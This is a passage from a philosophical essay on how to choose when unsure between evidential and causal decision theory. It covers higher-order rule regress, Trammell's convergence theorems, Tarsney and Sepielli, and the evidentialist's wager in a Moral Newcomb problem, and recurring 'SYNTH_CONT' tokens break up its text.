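Weatherson's central argument is about motives. In his example, Bruce can visit an art gallery or play video games with friends. He would enjoy the games more, and he is nearly sure, correctly, that welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship. But he gives some credence to John Stuart Mill's view that higher pleasures are worth more than lower ones. Weatherson thinks Bruce can rationally play the games. Bruce's only reason to visit the gallery would be a desire to increase his welfare, whatever that turns out to be, and Weatherson finds that desire perverse. People normally want the things that make up a good life, such as friends and health.

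Similarly, Martha's only reason to refuse the steak would be a desire to avoid doing wrong, whatever wrongness turns out to be. Michael Smith called this kind of motive a fetish. A good person rescues a drowning child because the child matters, not because rescuing is right. Sepielli (2016) sets out to answer this argument in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation* and says that Brian Hedden has also endorsed it.

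*Moral Uncertainty* contains several replies. One is that a person with a fetish for rightness can still act more or less rationally given what she cares about, so there is a norm for her to follow. Another is that good people care both about rightness and about what makes acts right. For example, suppose someone must press one of two buttons and has no idea what either does. She takes seriously one moral theory on which pressing either is right, and another on which pressing A is right and pressing B is wrong. A conscientious person would press A, although she cannot be thinking of anyone's welfare or of any promise. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord add that coming to see an act as wrong should lead people to care about what makes it wrong.

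The charge is weaker still against someone who buys the book. Martha doesn't know how much a cow's interests matter, but the agent in Newcomb's problem knows that he wants money, and he reads the book to learn how to pursue it. Weatherson could answer that the agent already knows how each choice relates to money. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever is in the opaque one, and people who take only the opaque box nearly always find a million. He just doesn't know which relation should guide him, and wanting to know that might seem like wanting to be rational as such. But nobody values causal or evidential expected value for its own sake. Someone who cares only about money, or only about saving lives, has a reason to ask which to use.

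### Acting against one's own judgement

Makins describes the main case for norms that respond to moral uncertainty as an analogy. People don't use one decision theory when unsure about the weather and another when unsure about an election. Without a special reason, they shouldn't treat uncertainty about morality differently. The same could be said of uncertainty about decision theory, and the dominance cases, such as Empty Box, support extending the analogy.

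A different argument relies on the enkratic principle, which forbids acting against one's judgement of what one ought to do. Suppose CDT is correct, but someone is certain that he ought to take one box. If he takes both anyway, he does what the correct theory requires, yet he seems irrational. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) uses this idea to argue that morally uncertain people are sometimes rationally required to hedge. He defends a conception of rationality on which the requirements on an agent derive from her beliefs about how choiceworthy her options are.

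In his 2014 paper, Weatherson accepts that someone who eats meat for pleasure while almost sure that it is wrong is a hypocrite. But he denies that merely having some credence that an act is worse makes doing it hypocritical. He adapts an example from Lara Buchak in which Annie receives evidence that slightly raises her credence that her brother did something horrible. She would no longer value their relationship if he had done it, but for now she can coherently value the relationship as much as before. In his 2019 book, Weatherson goes further and denies that hypocrisy is a vice.

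Annie's case points to a gap in the argument for hedging. In its simplest form, the enkratic principle requires an agent to do what he believes he ought to do. If someone with 70% credence in CDT has any belief about what he ought to do, it is that he ought to take both boxes. The simple principle therefore fits My Favourite Theory better than the credence-weighted rule, which recommends taking one box. To support hedging, the principle has to require agents to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, given their credences and the stakes. This version is plausible, but it is a stronger claim than that one shouldn't act against one's own judgement.

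Michael Titelbaum uses the enkratic principle to argue that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves irrational. Suppose rationality requires taking both boxes, but a person could rationally believe that it forbids this. He would violate the requirement if he took one box, and if he took both he would act against his own judgement, which the enkratic principle forbids. Assuming that a rational person can always avoid such a dilemma, the false belief cannot have been rational. So if CDT is correct, it is irrational to believe that one ought to act on EDT, and vice versa. If the claim also covers credences, any rule for dividing them between the two theories applies only to people who have already made a mistake.

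Those people would still need a rule, because an agent who accepts Titelbaum's conclusion can infer that at least one of his credences is mistaken, but not which one. The specialists can't tell him which, since many of them must be making the same kind of mistake.

Epistemologists discuss a similar problem about belief. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Horowitz 2022) gives the example of a pilot, Aisha, who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realises that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the sufferer noticing. At that altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Aisha's instruments still support her conclusion, but it would be reckless to fly on as if she were sure. One response is that she should believe she has enough fuel according to one norm, and suspend judgement according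 to another. Similarly, someone could say that the agent in Newcomb's problem should follow the correct theory in one sense of "should", and should read the book first in another.

### Two senses of "ought"

Using "ought" in only one sense would lead to a contradiction. Weatherson shows this for the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. The corresponding principle for decision theory is that it is irrational to choose an option that might be irrational when another definitely isn't.

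The agent in Empty Box has 90% credence in CDT, so he is 90% confident that taking both boxes is rational. He is certain that taking one box is rational, because EDT requires it and CDT permits it. The principle then implies that taking both boxes is irrational. If he is sure of the principle and of his own credences, he can deduce this, which contradicts his 90% confidence that taking both boxes is rational.

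Susan's choice also requires two senses of "should". If she can't get the letter, she should split the vial, even though that is slightly wrong on both moral views she takes seriously. If "should" had only one sense, this conclusion would give her a reason to reject both views, which it obviously does not.

For moral uncertainty, a common solution is to treat the first "ought" as moral and the second as rational. Ted Lockhart, for example, claims that it is irrational to risk doing wrong when a safe alternative is available. This avoids the contradiction, because an act can be morally permissible and still be an irrational risk. But EDT and CDT are already theories of rational choice. If an agent rationally ought to take both boxes according to the correct theory, it is unclear how it could also be true that he rationally ought to take only one. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty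 but do not resolve it.

They do mention a partial solution in a footnote. Some utilitarians think we should be neutral about risk and others think we should avoid it, and it is natural to treat these as two moral theories. We could similarly distinguish causal utilitarianism, on which we morally ought to maximise the causal expected value of people's wellbeing, from evidential utilitarianism, on which we morally ought to maximise its evidential expected value. An altruist who is unsure which to accept is morally uncertain, and she can ask what it is rational to do given that uncertainty.

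This works reasonably well for Clear Gum, where the choice is about saving children. MacAskill and colleagues accept that it won't work for every case, and the exceptions are awkward. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem plans to give his winnings to a malaria charity. He can describe his uncertainty as moral, so a rational norm applies to him. If he plans to spend the money on himself, no such norm applies, although the boxes, the predictor and his doubts are the same. Appealing to causal and evidential theories of prudence would bring back the original difficulty, because prudence is usually considered part of rationality.

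The solution also fails for some altruists. An altruist might be certain that morality only ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing, and that rationality determines how to pursue the better ones. If she is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct, she is uncertain about rationality, so it would be wrong to call her uncertainty moral. Even an altruist who does regard it as moral uncertainty needs a theory of rational choice to combine the two moral theories. If she uses expected value, she must decide between causal and evidential expected value whenever her choice is evidence about which theory is correct.

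A more promising answer is to distinguish two levels of the same "ought". *Moral Uncertainty* proposes this for morality, alongside the distinction between moral and rational. The first level concerns which act is right. The second concerns what to do given one's credences in the different answers and how much is at stake according to each. The levels need not be different in kind. If CDT is correct, an agent who refuses the book and takes both boxes may do what he rationally ought to do at the first level, but be irrational at the second because he ignores his own doubts. Externalists will deny that this second failing matters much, but they must then explain why it seems reckless for Susan not to buy the letter or for someone unsure about EDT to take the gum.

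### Decision-theoretic pluralism

The agent might also read the book and find that neither theory is the whole truth. Bales, in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018), argues that it can be indeterminate whether a choice is rationally permissible, and that EDT and CDT are two "sharpenings" of the notion, or ways of making it precise. We can similarly sharpen "tall" by drawing the line at 178 cm or at 182 cm. A man of 180 cm is tall by the first line but not by the second, and no further fact shows that one line is correct. If Bales is right, asking whether it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem may be a mistake similar to asking whether this man is really tall. An agent who is sure of this still has to choose, even though he has nothing to learn from the book.

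In Empty Box, the pluralist has an easy choice. He has a good reason to take one box, because doing so is permissible on both sharpenings, while taking both boxes is permissible on only one. In Newcomb's problem, each option is permissible on only one sharpening. A tempting rule is that he may choose any option that is permissible on at least one sharpening.

But this rule would allow him to take the gum in Clear Gum, however many lives were at stake under EDT. In Four-box Predictor, it would forbid the sensible compromise of taking A, C and D, because that choice is wrong on both sharpenings. So an agent who accepts that EDT and CDT both play a part in rational choice still needs a rule for combining them. Bales's *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* gives a counterexample to two existing accounts of when indeterminately permissible options are worth choosing, and offers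 two alternatives.

An agent may also be unsure whether pluralism is correct. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross object that the leading accounts of choice under uncertainty about values or reasons cannot be applied to someone with credence in an indeterminate theory. The credence-weighted rule has this problem because pluralism doesn't give each option a single value. Suppose the agent's credences are 0.4 in CDT, 0.3 in EDT and 0.3 in pluralism. He could apply the rule twice, using the causal values for pluralism the first time and the evidential values the second. The table shows the results for Newcomb's problem and for MacAskill's version with stakes of $10 under each theory.

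| Values used for pluralism | Newcomb's problem | Equal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | one box, by $293,000 | both boxes, by $4 |
| Evidential | one box, by $587,000 | one box, by $2 |

Either calculation implies that he should take one box in Newcomb's problem, so he doesn't need to decide between them. When the stakes are equal, they give different answers. Horton and Ross propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to permissible preferences. If each sharpening corresponds to a permissible set of preferences, he may take either one box or both when the stakes are equal.

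## Doubt about the meta-decision rule itself

Even if there are norms for decision-theoretic uncertainty, an agent may not know what they are. The arguments for the credence-weighted rule aren't conclusive, and some philosophers defend My Favourite Theory. So the agent can be as unsure about the meta-decision rule as about EDT and CDT.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has 70% credence in CDT and 30% in EDT. Under the credence-weighted rule, taking one box is better by $293,000. Under My Favourite Theory, he should follow CDT and take both boxes, which is better by $1,000. He also has 40% credence in the credence-weighted rule and 60% in My Favourite Theory.

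### Rules for choosing between rules

If EDT and CDT are first-order theories, the two meta-decision rules are second-order, and the agent needs a third-order rule to choose between them. He could follow the second-order rule he finds most probable. That is My Favourite Theory, so he would take both boxes. Or he could weight the second-order values by his credences in the two rules. If the stakes under My Favourite Theory are the $1,000 at stake under CDT, this puts one-boxing ahead by

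0.4 × $293,000 − 0.6 × $1,000 = $116,600

So the third-order rules disagree just as the second-order rules did. If he is unsure which of them is correct, he needs a fourth-order rule, and he can be unsure about that one too.

People propose meta-decision rules because they think an agent shouldn't ignore his doubts about decision theory, but an agent can also reasonably doubt any such rule. MacAskill and colleagues note that hedging would be safe if we were certain that the correct second-order rule endorses it. But they think we should give some credence to My Favourite Theory, which doesn't endorse hedging. They call the resulting regress a major challenge and assume that it has some solution.

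Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, argues that at least one norm applies to people whether or not they believe it. Suppose instead that every norm applies only to people who believe it. An agent then can't rely on a norm if he has any credence in a conflicting norm of the same order, unless some higher-order norm permits the choice despite his doubt. But a rational agent has some doubt at every order about whether any given option is permissible, so he is never permitted to do anything, even if he can reason flawlessly and without time or effort. Tarsney finds this result unacceptable.

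MacAskill's thesis treats the problem as a charge that it is arbitrary for a rule to take account of doubts about theories but not doubts about rules. He replies that ordinary decision theory is open to the same charge, since it takes account of doubts about facts but not doubts about theories. The only way to avoid all arbitrariness would be to ignore uncertainty and recommend whatever will in fact turn out best, which would mean giving up decision theory. This is a fair reply to critics who accept decision theory, but it doesn't tell an agent who doubts the rule what to do.

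MacAskill's other, more useful reply is that an agent can stop when all the rules the agent takes seriously at some order agree. If the agent above had 60% credence in the credence-weighted rule instead of 40%, both third-order rules would recommend taking one box, and the agent wouldn't need a fourth-order rule. MacAskill accepts that in some cases the rules never agree, and thinks there is then no fact about which option is most rational.

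A commenter on the 2013 post by wdmacaskill points out that Nozick's proposal faces no regress, because its weights on EDT and CDT don't represent uncertainty. That is true for someone who is certain of Nozick's proposal. Anyone else needs a rule for deciding how much influence to give it.

### Causal and evidential versions of the credence-weighted rule

An agent who is sure that he should weight theories by credence can still be unsure which credences to use. His choice may be evidence about which decision theory is correct, and there are then two versions of the credence-weighted rule:

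W_C(A) = Σ Cr(D) × V_D(A)

W_E(A) = Σ Cr(D | A) × V_D(A)

The causal version, W_C, uses the agent's current credence in each theory D, because his actions can't affect which decision theory is correct. The evidential version, W_E, uses his credence in D given that he performs act A.

In MacAskill's example, an agent faces a Newcomb problem with lives at stake. She has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. The clear box would save one million lives, and the opaque box would save two million or none. She is almost certain that the opaque box is full, but she would be almost certain that it was empty if she took both. She also thinks that what typical people do in Newcomb problems is good evidence about which theory is correct, and that she is typical. If she takes one box, her credence in EDT will rise to 52%. If she takes both, it will fall to 40%.

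| | Lives saved according to EDT | Lives saved according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| One box | about 2 million | about 2 million |
| Both boxes | about 1 million | about 3 million |

In millions of lives, the causal version gives

W_C(one box) = 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 2 = 2

W_C(both boxes) = 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98

and the evidential version gives

W_E(one box) = 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × 2 = 2

W_E(both boxes) = 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.2

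So the causal version recommends taking one box and the evidential version recommends taking both, the reverse of what CDT and EDT recommend. (Her credences fit together only if she is already about 92% sure that she will take one box. This lowers the causal values slightly, but it doesn't change either recommendation.)

The original dispute now recurs one level up. She could weight the two versions by her credences in them. With 20,000 lives at stake under the causal version and 200,000 under the evidential version, she should then take both boxes if her credence in the evidential version is above 1/11, or about 9%. But her choice may also be evidence about which version is correct, so this third-order rule has causal and evidential versions too, as does every rule above it.

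MacAskill thinks the example favours the causal version, because people who follow the evidential version foreseeably save about a million lives instead of two million. This is the one-boxers' complaint against CDT applied to meta-decision rules, so a causal decision theorist who rejects the complaint in Newcomb's problem can't put much weight on it here. A better objection is that the evidential version favours taking both boxes only because doing so is evidence for CDT, which values this choice at three million lives, even though CDT's being correct doesn't save anyone.

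The two versions differ only in the very rare cases where a choice is evidence about which decision theory is correct, so an agent who is unsure between them can almost always stop at the second order. wdmacaskill suggests there is probably a further version based on updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, but says he has not worked it out.

### When the values converge

Repeated doubt need not prevent an agent from reaching an answer, even if the rules disagree at every order. Suppose an option is worth 0 on one theory and 10 on another, and an agent gives the two theories equal credence. At each higher order, the agent gives equal credence to two rules. One averages the two values from the order below. The other is cautious, and gives three quarters of the weight to the lower value and a quarter to the higher.

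| Order | Lower value | Higher value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (the theories) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 3.125 | 3.75 | 0.625 |
| Fourth | 3.281 | 3.438 | 0.156 |

From the second order on, the cautious rule gives the lower value and averaging gives the higher one. The gap between them shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. Twice the lower value plus the higher value always equals 10, so both values converge to 10/3.

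Suppose the agent could instead have something worth exactly 3 on both theories. The second-order rules disagree about whether the uncertain option is better, but both third-order rules favour it. If the alternative is worth 3.5, the rules disagree until the fourth order, when both favour the alternative. The rules disagree at every order only if the alternative is worth exactly 10/3, because the cautious rule always values the uncertain option at slightly less than that and averaging always values it at slightly more. The two options are then equally good, but the agent could never discover this by checking whether the rules agree after a few orders. He would have to reason about the whole series, as the calculation above does.

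The economist Philip Trammell proved that such convergence happens quite generally. His first theorem gives every option in a finite set a definite overall value if the following conditions hold:

- The agent has credence in only finitely many rules.
- Each rule assigns a number to every option, whatever values it receives from the order below, and these numbers measure how much better one option is than another.
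- Each rule is continuous, so that small changes in the values it receives produce only small changes in the values it assigns.
- The same rule is correct at every order.
- When the values that an option receives at some order differ, its overall value lies strictly between the lowest and the highest. Trammell calls this the Dominance Principle.

Under these conditions, the lowest value can only rise from one order to the next and the highest can only fall, so each approaches a limit. Suppose the limits were different, say 3 and 4. Applying the rules to 3 and 4 would raise the lower value above 3. By continuity, applying them to values close enough to 3 and 4 would also raise the lower value above 3, so 3 could not be its limit.

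If the correct rule can change from one order to the next, each step might close less of the gap than the one before, and the values might never meet. Trammell's second theorem drops the conditions about continuity and sameness but extends the series beyond all the finite orders. A further rule takes account of the whole infinite series, another takes account of that rule, and so on through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The values must eventually meet if the agent accepts the Dominance Principle and has credence in only finitely many complete rules at each order.

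MacAskill's thesis contains an apparent counterexample. Option A is worth 1 on one theory and 0 on another, while option B is worth 0 and 4. The agent has credences of 18/23 and 5/23 in the theories. One rule maximises expected value and favours B, by 20/23 to 18/23. A risk-averse rule maximises the expected square root of an option's lead over the worst option, and favours A, by 18/23 to 10/23. The agent also has 18/23 credence in the first rule and 5/23 in the second. If he measures each rule's values from its worst option and changes the unit, he faces the original problem with A and B exchanged, so the recommendations alternate forever.

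Trammell replies that an agent can't rescale each order's values separately, because they all measure the same thing. He also objects that the square-root rule depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. In the units above, it gives B half the value that the first rule does. With a unit four times as large, B's 4 becomes a 1, and the two rules give B the same value. This is a good reason to exclude the square-root rule, but many other risk-averse rules are still available.

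Trammell sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT and assumes that an agent's act is not evidence about the state of the world. We can still apply his theorems to that dispute by starting from an option's causal and evidential expected values. But this works only if the choice isn't evidence about which decision theory is correct. In MacAskill's example with the lives, the choice was such evidence.

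### Rules that refuse to converge

The Dominance Principle excludes some familiar rules. Suppose the agent replaces his two rules with "take the lowest" and "take the highest". The option worth 0 or 10 is then worth 0 under one rule and 10 under the other at every order, so its values never converge. Trammell calls such rules "stubborn".

A single stubborn rule can be worse, because it can determine the choice however little credence it has. In one of Trammell's examples, an option is worth 1 with 99% probability and 0 otherwise, and the alternative is certain to be worth 0.0001. At every order the agent has 99% credence in maximising expected value and 1% in taking the lowest value. Maximising expected value gives the uncertain option a value of 0.99 at the first order and 0.9801 at the second, and each further order lowers it by another 1%. By the 917th order it is below 0.0001, so the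 agent favours the alternative. The values converge, but to 0, and no sensible person would choose the alternative on this basis.

Tarsney points out that My Favourite Theory isn't a compromising rule either, so Trammell's theorems don't cover the agent at the start of this section. We can still calculate what each rule recommends to him if his credences in the two kinds of rule stay at 40% and 60% at every order. My Favourite Theory always leads back to CDT and favours both boxes by $1,000. Weighting favours one box by $293,000 at the second order, $116,600 at the third, $46,040 at the fourth and only $204 by the eighth. At the ninth it favours both boxes by $518, and the rules agree from then on.

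But this answer is hard to take seriously, because his choice could depend on his opinion about eighth-order rules, and few people have an opinion about those. If he found weighting more probable than following the favourite at just one order below the ninth, the rules would eventually agree on taking one box instead.

Tarsney also considers a more modest hope of Sepielli's, that each higher order will rule out some options for good, or at least never bring any back. The set of options that might be permissible would then eventually stop shrinking. Tarsney replies that this wouldn't show that any of the remaining options is permissible. Someone with a little credence in permissive rules at every order would never rule out any option, but surely that doesn't make every option permissible for her.

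Trammell acknowledges that an agent may also be uncertain about the assumptions behind his theorems. An agent who is unsure of the Dominance Principle needs a way to account for that uncertainty, and the theorems can't provide one.

### Tarsney's answer

Tarsney accepts that some norm must apply regardless of what people believe, as normative externalists claim about first-order norms. But he gives this status only to a second-order norm, a version of the enkratic principle. It requires people to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it. Someone who doubts this norm should follow it anyway, so she doesn't need a third-order rule. What she ought to do still depends on her moral beliefs.

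He also argues for externalism without appealing to the regress. Any theory of rationality, once fully stated, requires something of everybody, including people who reject it, so its defenders must accept at least one norm that applies to people whether or not they believe it.

Tarsney also compares the regress to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument, but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds the rule of inference as another premise. The new argument needs a rule too, so Achilles never finishes. Tarsney thinks the enkratic principle is similarly a rule that people reason with, and doesn't have to be one of their premises.

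Suppose someone has read persuasive arguments that maximising expected choiceworthiness is a mistake, and is justifiably nearly certain of a rival rule. It seems perverse to call her irrational for following that rule. Tarsney answers this objection by arguing that rationality requires people's choices to cohere with their beliefs about what they have reason to do, but not with their beliefs about rationality itself, because being rational is important only as a way of doing what one has reason to do. He concedes that the norms of rationality then can't help people with their doubts about rationality.

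This concession matters for Newcomb's problem because EDT and CDT are theories of rationality, so the agent's uncertainty about them is of the kind that Tarsney's norm ignores. The norm also requires the agent to calculate expected choiceworthiness, which he could do causally or evidentially. If the causal calculation is correct, on a strict reading he should take both boxes however unsure he is. Tarsney's answer therefore defends hedging between moral theories but not between EDT and CDT, except perhaps for an altruist who can treat them as rival moral theories.

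A defender of hedging could instead claim that the credence-weighted rule applies to everyone, whatever they believe. That would stop the regress just as well. But Tarsney's reason for choosing his norm doesn't support this one, because what the credence-weighted rule recommends depends on a person's beliefs about rationality. Weatherson could also ask why, if one norm of rationality applies regardless of people's doubts, it shouldn't be CDT or EDT. I don't think Tarsney's argument gives the defender an answer.

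Whichever norm has this status must settle every choice, or the regress will start again at the choices it leaves open. Tarsney therefore words his norm so that an option is permissible whenever no other has higher expected choiceworthiness, which settles ties. He is less sure what to do about people who don't know how to put two moral theories on a common scale. He suggests treating each possible scale as belonging to a separate version of the theory and dividing one's credence among the versions. EDT and CDT share a value function, so they don't need this step.

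### Sepielli's answer

Sepielli's *Should You Look Before You Leap?* separates two problems. The first concerns what an adviser, Tim, can consistently say. Tim recommends a meta-rule, A, to someone who is uncertain about morality. She replies that she is uncertain about A too, so he offers her a rule for that uncertainty, and its advice conflicts with A's. If he tells her to stick to A, he ignores her uncertainty, though uncertainty was his reason for offering A. If he tells her to follow the new rule, he seems to take back his earlier advice.

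One response is to posit different orders of subjective rightness, as Sepielli (2017) does in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, so that an act can be right at one order and wrong at the next. Tim's pieces of advice then don't contradict each other, but she still has to act on one of them.

That leads to Sepielli's second problem, how rules can guide anyone whose uncertainty has no upper limit. He distinguishes a disposition to doubt, which he has towards anything he wouldn't bet his life on, from the conscious feeling of not knowing what to do. He has only the disposition when it comes to guitar strings, so he can simply play a chord. With a banjo he also has the feeling, so he has to try to play one. Sepielli thinks people need a rule only for conscious uncertainty, which stops after a few orders, so the regress ends.

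He admits that this explains how people manage to act, but not whether they are right to. In his example, a doctor is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child. She then takes a large gulp of coffee, or hears "Eye of the Tiger" on the hospital radio, and writes the prescription with sudden confidence, which is no safer than writing it while still in doubt.

Sepielli concludes that meta-rules can postpone recklessness but can't eliminate it. At some point everyone acts on a rule without having considered the alternatives. But after comparing several rules, it is better to act on a further rule in this way than to act on just one of those compared, because that gives no weight to the others that one thinks may be correct.

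This seems reasonable as advice to people with limited time. The agent in Newcomb's problem would at least learn how much depends on his choice of rule. But the advice doesn't tell him when he has gone far enough. At the third order he already has one rule favoring each choice, and going to the fourth doesn't help.

### Rules applied to themselves

The agent could try to avoid the hierarchy by putting all theories and rules on a single list and applying the credence-weighted rule to everything on it. The rule itself must then be on the list. Let c be his credence in EDT, d his credence in CDT and r his credence in the rule:

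W(A) = c × EEV(A) + d × CEV(A) + r × W(A)

The unknown W(A) is on both sides, but this is harmless as long as r is less than 1. Solving for it gives

W(A) = (c × EEV(A) + d × CEV(A)) / (1 − r)

Credence in the rule itself only scales up the other credences, so 20% credence in EDT, 30% in CDT and 50% in the rule gives the same result as 40% in EDT and 60% in CDT.

My Favourite Theory does worse when it is itself on the agent's list of theories. Suppose he has 40% credence in it, 35% in CDT and 25% in EDT. Under My Favourite Theory, he should follow the most probable item on the list, which is My Favourite Theory. Either choice is consistent with that instruction, so it gives him no guidance. If he adds the credence-weighted rule to the list, its values are undetermined too, because they depend partly on My Favourite Theory's.

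A single list doesn't remove the original problem either, because the agent can doubt that he should apply the credence-weighted rule to the whole list. Tarsney makes a similar point about norms that respond to beliefs at every order at once. If such norms exist, people can be uncertain about them, and would then need still higher norms to deal with that uncertainty.

Following a rule can also require abandoning it. Suppose someone has always followed My Favourite Theory but now has 60% credence in the credence-weighted rule. If he applies My Favourite Theory to the rules themselves, he should switch to the credence-weighted rule. This is no more contradictory than a constitution that allows its own repeal. But he can't treat My Favourite Theory as his most basic rule while also applying it to every question, including which rule to follow. Tarsney cites the philosopher Adam Elga, who holds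 that any fundamental policy must be dogmatic about its own correctness.

Adopting a rule is also an act that EDT and CDT can evaluate, and choosing a rule for Newcomb's problem is itself a Newcomb problem. Suppose the predictor has already foreseen everything the agent will do and filled the boxes, and the agent is now deciding which rule to adopt. The agent has 70% credence in CDT and 30% in EDT, and will take one box under the credence-weighted rule but both under My Favourite Theory. According to CDT, My Favourite Theory is better by $1,000, because the contents of the boxes are fixed. According to EDT, the credence-weighted rule is better by $979,000.

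If he uses the credence-weighted rule to make this choice, he should adopt the credence-weighted rule, by a margin of $293,000. If he uses My Favourite Theory, he should follow CDT, and so adopt My Favourite Theory. Each rule recommends itself, so he can't use self-recommendation to choose between them. My Favourite Theory can also give conflicting answers. If he has 60% credence in the credence-weighted rule, he should switch to it when he asks which rule is most probably correct, but keep My Favourite Theory when he asks which rule it would be best to adopt.

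## The Moral Newcomb problem and the evidentialist's wager

MacAskill and colleagues leave the regress unsolved, but argue that if an altruist ought to hedge at all, she should usually act on EDT, even when she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. They call this argument the evidentialist's wager, and three of the five authors had thought of it independently. It relies on the choices of a great many people the altruist will never meet.

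### Ten doses or one

In Moral Newcomb, the clear box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The opaque box holds ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Each dose saves one life. If the predictor is 99% reliable:

EEV(one box) = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives

EEV(both boxes) = 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1 lives

EDT therefore favours one box by 8.8 lives, while CDT favours both boxes by one life. Under the credence-weighted rule, the agent should take one box if her credence in EDT exceeds 1/9.8, or about 10%. This threshold is higher than the 0.1% in the ordinary Newcomb problem because the opaque prize is only ten times the clear one, rather than a thousand times. So someone with 5% credence in EDT should take both boxes here, as long as her choice isn't evidence about anyone else's.

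### How distant agents raise the stakes

The wager depends on the following premises:

- The agent has some credence in EDT.
- She ought to hedge between EDT and CDT.
- A life has the same value in both theories' calculations.
- She is an altruist, who cares about lives wherever they are and whoever saves them.
- Many other agents face problems like hers, and her choice is evidence about theirs.

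An agent who gives EDT no credence because of XOR Blackmail, or who follows My Favourite Theory, need not consider the wager further. For everyone else, the argument depends on their altruism and on the other agents.

Suppose one other person, on a distant planet, also faces Moral Newcomb. He and the altruist cannot communicate, but they think alike, and her taking one box would raise her probability that he takes one box by one percentage point. If he takes one box, she should expect him to save 8.8 more lives than if he takes both. Her own one-boxing is therefore evidence of an extra 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives saved on his planet. With N such people, her stakes under EDT become

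8.8 × (1 + 0.01 × N) lives

CDT's stakes don't change. Let X be the number of lives she expects the others to save, and let p be her probability that her own opaque box is full. Nothing she does can affect either, so

CEV(one box) = 10p + X

CEV(both boxes) = 10p + 1 + X

and taking both boxes is still better by exactly one life, however large X is.

MacAskill and colleagues then consider an agent with only 1% credence in EDT. One-boxing has the higher weighted value for her only if EDT's stakes are more than 0.99/0.01 = 99 lives. This is 11.25 times the original 8.8, so 1 + 0.01 × N must exceed 11.25. The options tie at N = 1,025 correlated agents, and one more makes one-boxing the better choice.

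| Correlated agents | Stakes under EDT | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 lives | 10% |
| 100 | 17.6 lives | 5.4% |
| 1,025 | 99 lives | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 88,000 lives | 0.0011% |

The wager depends on altruism. A selfish agent in the money version of Newcomb's problem gains nothing from a stranger's million, so her stakes remain $979,000 and $1,000 however many people think as she does. The wager can still work for a partial altruist, but it requires more correlated agents. Someone who counts a distant life as worth a hundredth of a nearby one needs 102,500 instead of 1,025.

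To show that there could be enough agents, MacAskill and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimates that Earth could sustain 10^16 human lives of normal length in the future, and that there could be 10^34 years of life if people spread beyond Earth, or 10^54 if life becomes mainly digital. If the lowest estimate is right, and only one person in a billion faces a problem like Moral Newcomb and is correlated with the altruist at one percentage point, there are still ten million such people. A credence in EDT of about 1 in 880,000 is then enough to favour taking one box.

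MacAskill and colleagues call their numbers conservative but expect reasonable people to disagree about them. They add that someone who rejects the wager only because of the numbers has already conceded the surprising point that her beliefs about people in the far future affect how she should act when unsure which decision theory is correct.

They also think that the wager applies not just to Moral Newcomb but to most choices in which EDT and CDT conflict. Large numbers of similar agents can produce such a conflict without any reliable predictors. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, mentions that decision theorists often cite large elections as a realistic example. According to CDT, a citizen should consider only what her own vote might change, while EDT says she should also consider that her voting is evidence that many like-minded people will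 vote.

### Where a correlation of one percentage point could come from

The figure of one percentage point is an illustration, and it needs some support. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, gives a definition that fits the wager well. The correlation of Bob's choice with Alice's, from Alice's point of view, is

d = P(Bob takes one box | Alice takes one box) − P(Bob takes one box | Alice takes both)

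He assumes that such correlations arise only because agents believe they may be following similar algorithms, and so may act alike.

A simple model shows how large d might be. Suppose Alice regards herself as a typical member of a group of people who reason as she does. To begin with, she considers every possible share of one-boxers in the group equally likely. She then watches n members choose. By the standard formula for learning from such samples, her own choice shifts her probability that the next member takes one box by

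d = 1 / (n + 3)

d is 1/3 if she has watched nobody, 1/100 if she has watched 97 people, and about one in a million if she has watched a million. Her choice is one more observation, which matters less the more observations she already has.

In this model, an agent with 1% credence in EDT needs the number of people she hasn't observed, multiplied by d, to exceed 10.25. So she needs roughly ten unobserved people for each one she has observed. If the future is as populous as Bostrom's estimates suggest, that is a modest requirement, and even reading every survey ever taken about Newcomb's problem would not defeat the wager.

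Correlation can also run in only one direction. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol sitting in a circle, where each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each learns whether that person has already paid. Alice's choice therefore gives her little evidence about the neighbour on her right, whose choice she already knows, but much more about the neighbour on her left. Correlation thus depends on what an agent still doesn't know, as well as on how similar the two agents' minds are.

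### Hedgers and convinced evidentialists

In the model, Alice's choice is informative in the same way as a stranger's. But Alice knows why she is making it, and this can change what she learns from it. Oesterheld discusses a medical version of Newcomb's problem in which a gene gives people a desire to chew gum. Someone hears about the study that found this, applies EDT and decides not to chew. Their decision tells them little about whether they have the gene, because their reasoning already explains it. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no longer evidence of rain once you know that the sprinkler was on.

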